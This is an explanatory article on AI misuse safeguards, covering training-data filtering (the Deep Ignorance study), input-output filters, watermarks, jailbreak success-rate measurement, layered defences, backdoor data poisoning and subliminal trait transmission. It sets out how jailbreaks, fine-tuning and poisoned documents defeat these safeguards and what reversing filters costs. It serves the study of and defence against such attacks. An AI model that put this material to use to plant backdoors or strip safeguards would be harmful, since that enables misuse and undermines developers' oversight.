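# How AI data filters, input-output filters and watermarks are circumvented, and what combining safeguards changes

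## What the safeguards do and how their failure is measured

AI safeguards are technical or organisational measures meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm, or to trace such use afterwards. The systems are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and similar models that produce images, audio and video. Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, and the model learns hazardous information along with the rest. Much of the knowledge that lets a model help a student with a virology course can also let it help someone who wants to spread a disease.

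Developers apply safeguards at several points. A data filter removes dangerous material before training, an input-output filter screens the finished model's inputs and outputs, and a watermark marks the outputs as AI-generated. People have found ways around all three. It is unclear how much this matters, because a safeguard that a specialist can defeat in a week may still stop nearly everybody else, and developers rarely rely on only one.

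### One request, from training data to answer

Suppose that a person with no laboratory training asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus.

The earliest safeguard is the data filter. While the developer assembles the training data, software removes documents on subjects such as dangerous pathogens. If the filter works well, the model learns little about those subjects, and clever prompts cannot extract much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, identifies cost, sorting errors and the many languages of internet text as obstacles to filtering. Whether a document is harmful also depends on context, since a vaccine researcher may need a paper that a biosecurity officer considers dangerous. Filtering seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour.

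Refusal training teaches a model that has learned harmful knowledge to decline harmful requests, commonly by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. The knowledge stays in the model, so a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, can still bring it out. In adversarial training, developers attack their own models and train them on the attacks that work. This helps, but developers can only train against failures already found. One crowd-sourcing project that Bengio and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

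An input-output filter sits outside the model. The input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and the output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. The check is often itself a trained model, called a classifier. Using both filters helps because a disguised request may pass the input filter, but a plain answer to it must still pass the output filter. The filters limit what a user obtains only while they are running, and they don't change what the model has learned. They also use computing power on every request, including harmless ones.

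With account monitoring, the provider reviews a customer's requests over time and can close the account. This safeguard is the best placed to catch a harmful project split into requests that each look harmless enough to pass a filter, though some misuse of this kind remains hard to detect. Strict enforcement can also shut out people probing the model for legitimate safety research.

Finally, the answer may carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that software can later recognise, such as a slight bias in word choice or faint changes to pixels or sound waves. A watermark doesn't block anything, so the person asking about the virus still gets the full answer. It matters only if someone later finds the text and wants to know where it came from. Watermarks are more useful against fake photographs or cloned voices, where the harm depends on people mistaking them for real. Provenance metadata,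 a signed record attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was made, serves a similar purpose. People can strip or forge both watermarks and metadata.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these obstacles depend on the model being hosted, which means it runs on the provider's computers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the provider's systems, where it can be filtered, logged or refused. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the provider can repair the filter for all users at once.

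An open-weight model comes without that control. Its weights, the numbers set in training that turn a request into an answer, are a file that anyone can download, run and alter. The input-output filter is a separate program that the user doesn't have to run, and there is no account to monitor. The watermarking step is usually outside the weights too. Refusal training does change the weights, but further training can undo it. Further training can also undo "unlearning", which tries to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has acquired it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 supplement to the same series, cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

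Only the data filter remains, which is why people who worry about open-weight models focus on it so much. Nobody can restore knowledge the model never learned, although they can try to train the model on it.

Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone. A hosting website can take a model down, which will deter casual users, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, and no one can make their owners install a fix. Open release still has real benefits, since it lets researchers examine models closely, developers adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers.

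This matters because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recent open-weight models perform about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. One of the recent models is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated its overall capabilities as about level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can remove GLM-5.2's safety controls and run it without any commercial provider. A filter on a hosted model may therefore delay access to similar unfiltered help by a matter of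 months, which can still be useful, particularly if defenders use the time.

### Four measures

**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains the harmful result. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose testers put 200 harmful requests to a model ten times each, and 60 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, spread over 50 different requests. The rate is 3% of attempts and 25% of requests, and either figure could correctly be reported as the attack success rate.

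A **false positive** is a harmless request that a filter blocks, or human-made content that a detector flags as AI-made. Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and its filter catches 95 of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks 5,000 harmless requests a day, and fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Making the filter stricter blocks more harmless requests, which annoys customers.

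A **universal jailbreak** works on most harmful requests in a field. A trick that gets answers to 2 of 100 dangerous biology questions reveals a flaw for the developer to fix, but if it gets answers to 85, the filter provides almost no protection. Universal jailbreaks matter because a serious project needs many answers in a row. AISI has found them in every system it has tested.

**Uplift** is how much further a person gets towards causing harm with the AI system than with the other means available. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if 20 of 100 people in the internet group had succeeded,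 their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which corresponds to 54 people in 100. Someone with a feasible protocol would also still have to carry it out successfully in a laboratory to produce a virus.

### What a success rate leaves out

Attack success rate is the figure that papers and companies quote most, and it is easy to misuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first attack was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. If an attack has a chance *p* of working on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of working at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try therefore has a 98% chance of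 working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a request, without a jailbreak, would produce a harmful answer. An earlier study had reported that Llama 2, an old and fairly cautious model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 31% of a set of 160 requests when asked each one once with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request, on a setting that makes answers vary widely, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges to decide what counted as harmful, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the jailbreak did little better than repeated plain requests.

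The judge is usually another model, and its mistakes can distort the results. In a worked example from the same paper, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The test requests can be faulty too. Of ten "harmful" political requests in one widely used set, the team found only one that clearly broke the company policy in question.

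Whether a safeguard fails also depends on the attacker. Someone with a model's weights can try thousands of times in private, while someone attacking a hosted model may lose the account after three suspicious requests. At a 1% success rate per try, three tries give a 3% chance of success. Skill matters just as much. AISI found that the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Judged by success rate alone, both models would count as broken. Failure can also be measured by how much money an attack costs, which differs widely between companies. In identical tests that the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of four leading models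 broke for under $300 each while the other two held.

An attack success rate is almost meaningless unless the report states the attacker's skill, access and number of tries. Comparisons between rates that lack these details deserve even more suspicion.

### Layers

Because every safeguard sometimes fails, developers use several, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. The usual picture comes from the psychologist James Reason, who in 1990 described an organisation's defences against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that shift and change size, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Bengio and colleagues use the same picture for AI, and compare layered safeguards with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although none works perfectly alone. Some safeguards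 lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials that a biological attack would need, and these still work when the attacker has an open-weight model.

In Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, the holes in successive safeguards line up by chance, but in misuse an adaptive attacker, one who studies a safeguard and changes approach in response, deliberately searches for holes that line up. If two filters also share a blind spot, the second adds much less protection than its own failure rate suggests, a problem known as correlated failure.

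The February 2026 report rates each safeguard separately. The first three columns below summarize its ratings, and the last adds how each safeguard differs between hosted and open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Rated strength | Rated weakness | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Useful, including for open-weight models | Sorting errors; hard to do at scale | Stays in place |
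| Refusal and adversarial training | Effective at resisting misuse | New attacks keep succeeding | Further training can remove it |
| Input-output filter | Very effective against accidental harm and misuse | Extra computing; open to some attacks | User can leave it out |
| Account monitoring | Lets developers cut off malicious users | Some misuse is hard to detect; can hinder safety research | Gone |
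| Watermark and metadata | Make AI content easier to recognise | Forgery and removal | User can usually leave them out |

The report gives these ratings in words, explaining that evidence on how safeguards perform in real use is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. It is more hopeful about layered safeguards than about any single measure, and states that layers "can offer much stronger protection". The November 2025 update uses the same phrase, but also cites research in which attackers broke through several layers with an attack designed for each. Its headline figure is that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. By the formula above, a success rate of roughly 7% per try would produce that result. The figure is based on developers' own reports for models released up to mid-2025, and it fell over that period.

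The evidence on whether defenders are gaining is mixed. Bengio and colleagues see some signs that getting round safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them, mainly from work on tampering with training data. AISI's 40-fold rise in the effort needed for jailbreaks suggests the opposite, but it applies only to the best-defended models and certain kinds of request. The update calls the overall effectiveness of current measures "uncertain". By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, written for the United Nations, had warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

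## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data: the Deep Ignorance experiment

The data filter is the only safeguard in the table above that stays in place after a developer publishes a model's weights. Testing how well it works is expensive because researchers have to train the same model from scratch at least twice, with and without the dangerous documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their training runs cost up to $476,000 in computing.

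The experiment used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. Experts wrote its questions about subjects close to biological weapons, such as laboratory techniques in virology, and left out anything hazardous in itself. A model that fails the test probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, though the test doesn't measure that directly.

### Two screens

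The first screen uses a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make it, the team had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the dangerous subjects, then dropped the terms that were also common in the rest of biology. Software searched every training document for the terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of 410 million web documents were kept at this step without further checks. The search took very little computation because looking up words doesn't require AI.

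In testing, the list alone caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share must be even higher on the open web, where dangerous documents are much rarer than in the test set.

The second screen is therefore a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that checks only the flagged documents. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team also had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and news-style articles, since dangerous knowledge can appear in those forms too. The classifier processes a long document in pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold. The team set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a very low score could lead to rejection. At a threshold of 0.5,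 the two screens together would have removed under 1% of the main web collection.

Training had two phases, the first on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and the second on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science. The "strong filter" used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak filter" did the same in the first phase but used both the word list and the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on a normal amount of science.

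Running both screens on all the data would add 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. Filtering took a larger share of machine time than of computation. It occupied 80 processors for a day and a half, while training a model took 128 processors about five days. But a developer can reuse a filtered dataset for many models.

### What the models no longer knew

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, where guessing scores 25%, and three other language models all correctly answered the same 405 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also ran a second version of the test that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

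| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subjects, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Dangerous subjects, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which a biology filter wouldn't remove. General knowledge hardly changed, but the unfiltered model scored only 45% on MMLU, so it had little advanced science to lose.

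Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. Scores fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above guessing. By the same calculation, the strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed 42% of the score above guessing with the answer options shown and all of it with the options hidden, while the weak filter removed 50% and 84%. The two teams used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's experiment showed no significant drop on tests of prose, code and general knowledge either.

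Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do very well in testing and fail in use. They tried six ways of spotting harmful documents. The most accurate was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on every document, so they used a much smaller trained classifier that was nearly as accurate. When they added the prompted classifier as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They attribute this to having tested the classifiers on AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages.

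It is hard to know how much companies filter in practice. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related data when it trained its open-weight model, with particular attention to biosecurity. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on Deep Ignorance, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements, and none gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

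### Teaching the knowledge back

The main attraction of filtering is that it should be hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models further on papers about the dangerous subjects, as anyone who had downloaded the weights could. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

For comparison, the team took the unfiltered model and suppressed its knowledge afterwards. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. A variant adds a form of adversarial training. Before any tampering, these methods did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on questions that showed the answer options. Under further training, they failed more than ten times sooner than filtering did. Earlier such methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking also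 quickly lost its effect when the team trained the model on harmless encyclopedia text, which a user might do with no bad intent. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same training. This fits an older suspicion that unlearning mostly hides knowledge and leaves it in the weights.

Even if filtering makes it ten times harder to teach a model dangerous knowledge, doing so can still be fairly easy. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more, but they expect data to be one. The WMDP tests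 and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous material would need rarer expertise. It is unknown how good such a collection has to be for the training to work.

That defence is weaker where the data are public, as they are for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences, which biologists use for tasks such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering has been their main safeguard. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, left out large sets of viral data. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predictions about viral proteins and left them about as good on everything else. Further training on the missing sequences restored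 almost all of the lost performance, for under $80 even for the largest model. The study measured predictions and not the ability to do harm, but a safeguard that can be removed for $80 will mainly stop people who lack the skill to train a model.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning is also less settled than the Deep Ignorance result suggests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. In their largest models, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. The subject, the unlearning method and the measure all differ from those in Deep Ignorance, so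 it isn't clear which of them explains the difference in results.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the knowledge harder to teach back. They also removed medical documents, but kept some as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model of about 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model 20-fold, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised it only to 0.15 million. Even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount of text, equivalent to about 20 novels. On medical test questions, the model's advantage over one with a finer-grained filter had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

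Several of these studies report that filtering works better as models grow. The gap between what a filtered and an unfiltered model know widens with size, mainly because the unfiltered model learns so much more, but this doesn't mean the gap is harder to close. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a model with nine times as many parameters needed slightly less text to undo the plain filter. In the protein models, the cost of recovery rose with size, though only to tens of dollars. The largest model of known size in any of this work is still the 6.9-billion-parameter one from 2025.

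### What a filter doesn't reach

A filter can only remove what it recognises. The Deep Ignorance word list missed about 2% of dangerous documents in testing, and the test documents were mostly scientific papers or rewrites of them, in English. Nobody knows the figure for forum posts or badly scanned textbooks. Small errors matter, because a good learner may need only a few examples. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their filter's labels, even a slight rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but the models then got worse at everything else as well. (Poisoned documents and "subliminal" training data, which change a model's behaviour without containing anything a filter would recognise as dangerous, are a separate problem.)

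Filtering is difficult partly because dangerous and harmless text often appear in the same document. A news story about farming may contain two sentences on a disease, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the story. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens. Their classifier marks the medical words and phrases in each document, and the model either learns nothing from them or gets a blank in their place. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this did less damage to knowledge of related biology than document filtering did. Blanking out tokens left the largest models about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. The case for filtering tokens is also much stronger when someone tries to restore the knowledge. Undoing the blanking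 took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, compared with 1.5 times for document filtering.

Next, a model may work out dangerous conclusions from harmless facts. Human scientists discovered the dangerous knowledge themselves, so a capable enough model could presumably do so again. The direct evidence is thin and mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models didn't readily apply what they had learned from one family of viruses to another, which suggests that leaving a family out creates a real gap. But when they gave their largest filtered model extra training on laboratory results for *non-viral* proteins, it recovered 63% of the performance on viral proteins lost to filtering on one set of tests, and 33% on another. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn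 a subject from the few examples that slip through. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which would give an output filter much more text to catch.

The most important limit for current products is that filtered models can still use information they read in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. This is close to normal use, since chatbots and AI agents now routinely search the web. The team argues that if a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it too, so the model adds little. That seems right for a fact in a single abstract, but it is less convincing for a project where the hard part is finding, combining and correcting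 information from dozens of papers, which agents are increasingly good at.

### Filtering with other defences

Circuit breaking protects better than filtering when the prompt supplies the dangerous information. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given the summary, because the method disrupts how the model processes the subject, whatever the source of the text. When O'Brien and colleagues applied both defences to one model, it resisted direct interference with its internal activity and prompts containing worked examples better than a model with filtering alone. On other tests, the combination did about as well as either defence alone.

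None of the models withstood an attacker who both trained them further and supplied the missing information in the prompt. One would expect this, because filtering doesn't protect against information supplied in the prompt, and further training removes circuit breaking, the layer that does. The combination should hold up better on a hosted model, where the provider controls further training, than on an open-weight model, where an attacker can easily remove circuit breaking.

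A second combination failed. The team had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors and mixed the results into the training data, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous subjects afterwards. The team suspects that the models still learned enough of the vocabulary from the fake papers to guess well.

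Filtering could interfere with refusal training, since a model may need to know a subject to recognise and decline questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's tests, whether it did depended on the kind of filter. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

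### What filtering costs, and which skills it suits

Critics usually object that filtering removes useful science. A narrow filter leaves textbooks on related topics in the training data, but a capable model can use them to work out what was removed. A filter broad enough to prevent that would make the model a poor assistant for biologists, who are among the people with the most to gain from it.

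The measurements partly support this. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents raised the error on medical questions by 1.27 units, on biology questions by 0.44 and on other subjects by 0.03. The filtering mainly affected medicine, as intended, but the error on biology, the most closely related subject, rose about a third as much. The unchanged MMLU scores in Deep Ignorance are weak evidence against the objection, because a test on which the unfiltered model scores 45% can't detect losses that would matter to a research biologist.

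A better reply is that developers can give different users different models. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use dangerous information in a prompt then becomes an advantage, since a provider could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted users only.

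Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have developed a method called GRAM that produces versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes, so the knowledge collects there. The developer can later delete or keep each group, so four subjects give 16 possible versions of the model (Anthropic, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*). In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was about as hard to teach back. An earlier method of the same type, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), removed slightly less biology knowledge than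 a filter did when the researchers tuned the method to keep the complete version capable. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

Filtering training data doesn't help much with behaviour that doesn't depend on particular facts. Two other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

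Coding is difficult for a related reason. The skill that makes a model valuable to programmers also helps people who attack computer systems, and Bengio and colleagues give this as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good chatbot, but leaving out enough code to make a model bad at hacking would ruin it as a programming assistant. Cybersecurity was one of GRAM's four subjects, and removing that group worked about as well as filtering. But the researchers measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text, and didn't test whether it had become worse at breaking into computers. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

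## Harmful influence that passes a content filter: poisoned documents and subliminal learning

The filters in the Deep Ignorance experiment searched for documents about a known subject. Other training text can change how a model behaves without teaching it any dangerous facts, and a developer trying to remove it may not know what to search for. A few hundred documents are sometimes enough to change a model's behavior, and some training text contains no visible sign of what it teaches.

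### The 250-document result

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change the model that learns from it. Developers take most of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

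Researchers used to assume that poisoning a model required controlling a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would have required an impractical amount of poisoned text. To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The normal amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the normal amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

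The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its continuations became. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

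Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed about the same when the team changed only the amount of clean text and not the model's size. In a separate test on a finished model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently.

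### What a 99% filter would achieve

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000.

A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would let through two or three of 250, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. But if an attacker planted 25,000, 250 would still get through. Those 25,000 documents would make up 0.016% of the data, about a sixth of the share that earlier research assumed an attacker would need with no filter. To let through fewer than 100 of them, the filter would have to catch more than 99.6%. A bigger training set doesn't relax this requirement, because the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

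The calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents at random. Real filters tend to miss whole types of document, so one that catches 99% of the poison in a test set might catch none of a type its developers didn't anticipate. False positives are a smaller problem here than in a chatbot because a developer can discard a lot of harmless text, as Deep Ignorance did, but it is difficult to know what to discard.

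### How serious is it?

The experiment left out steps that a real attack would need. The team put the documents into the training data themselves, and Anthropic argues that the attacker's main obstacle was always getting text into a real training set. The largest model was small by current standards. The team also didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

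Work from 2026 fills some of these gaps, mostly with results that favour the attacker. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that outsiders can get their text into training sets collected from the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, a harmful backdoor planted in the original training data could survive the developer's clean follow-up training, especially in the larger models.

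The number needed is not always 250, however. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to add a more complicated hidden behaviour to AI agents. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no attack worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half of the data.

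Experts disagree about whether the 250-document result favours attackers or defenders. Bengio and colleagues base their view that attackers may be gaining on defenders partly on this result. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to a set of documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This order helps the defender only if the inspection can detect the poisoning.

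### Subliminal learning

A poisoned document usually contains some version of what a model learns from it. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model learns something from data that contain no recognisable trace of it. This arises in distillation, a common way to make smaller and cheaper models, in which developers train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher.

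Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. The researchers first give the teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through instructions or extra training. The teacher then does an unrelated task, typically continuing lists of random numbers. A filter removes any reply that refers to the trait or isn't in the required format. The student, which begins as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining replies. The researchers then ask it for its favourite animal. A control student trains on number lists from a model without the trait. If only the first student comes to prefer owls, the cause can't be training on number lists in general.

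In the original work, student models whose teacher model preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. A general tendency to behave badly also passed through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

Number lists are unusual training data for a chatbot, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary English in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Their teacher, a small OpenAI model told to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. An AI judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Compared with a student of a neutral teacher, a student trained on the remaining paraphrases still showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The increase was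 only two or three points for wolves and elephants, and there was no clear effect for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

Anyone reading that last dataset would expect it to make a model dislike dolphins. Statistical checks may not help much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher model that prefers pandas from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might be more accurate, but it would need examples from a teacher already known to have the trait.

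### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that extra training has since moved the teacher's by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. In the simplest version of distillation, one small training step to close that gap changes the student's parameters by *ηJᵀJd*, where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by *d*:

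*d* · *ηJᵀJd* = *η*|*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. The argument doesn't depend on what the text is about.

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student models sharing a starting point. A parameter change that makes one model express a preference for owls would do something else, or nothing in particular, in a model whose parameters are arranged differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes this point and notes that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's replies destroys the effect. The signal therefore seems to lie in fine details of the teacher's choices rather than in the numbers' meaning.

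The theorem's guarantee is limited. It covers a single small step near the starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses, but real training takes many steps. A student that moves slightly towards the teacher also won't necessarily show any particular trait. In many of the experiments, the teacher gets its trait from instructions, so its parameters never change.

### Where the effect appears and where it doesn't

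Repeat experiments confirm the effect but show that it is inconsistent. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Trump, and in 0.06% after training on neutral numbers. But the same model became less likely to name dogs, tigers or elephants after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers did. A model from the French company Mistral picked up almost none of the teachers' traits, and nobody yet knows why.

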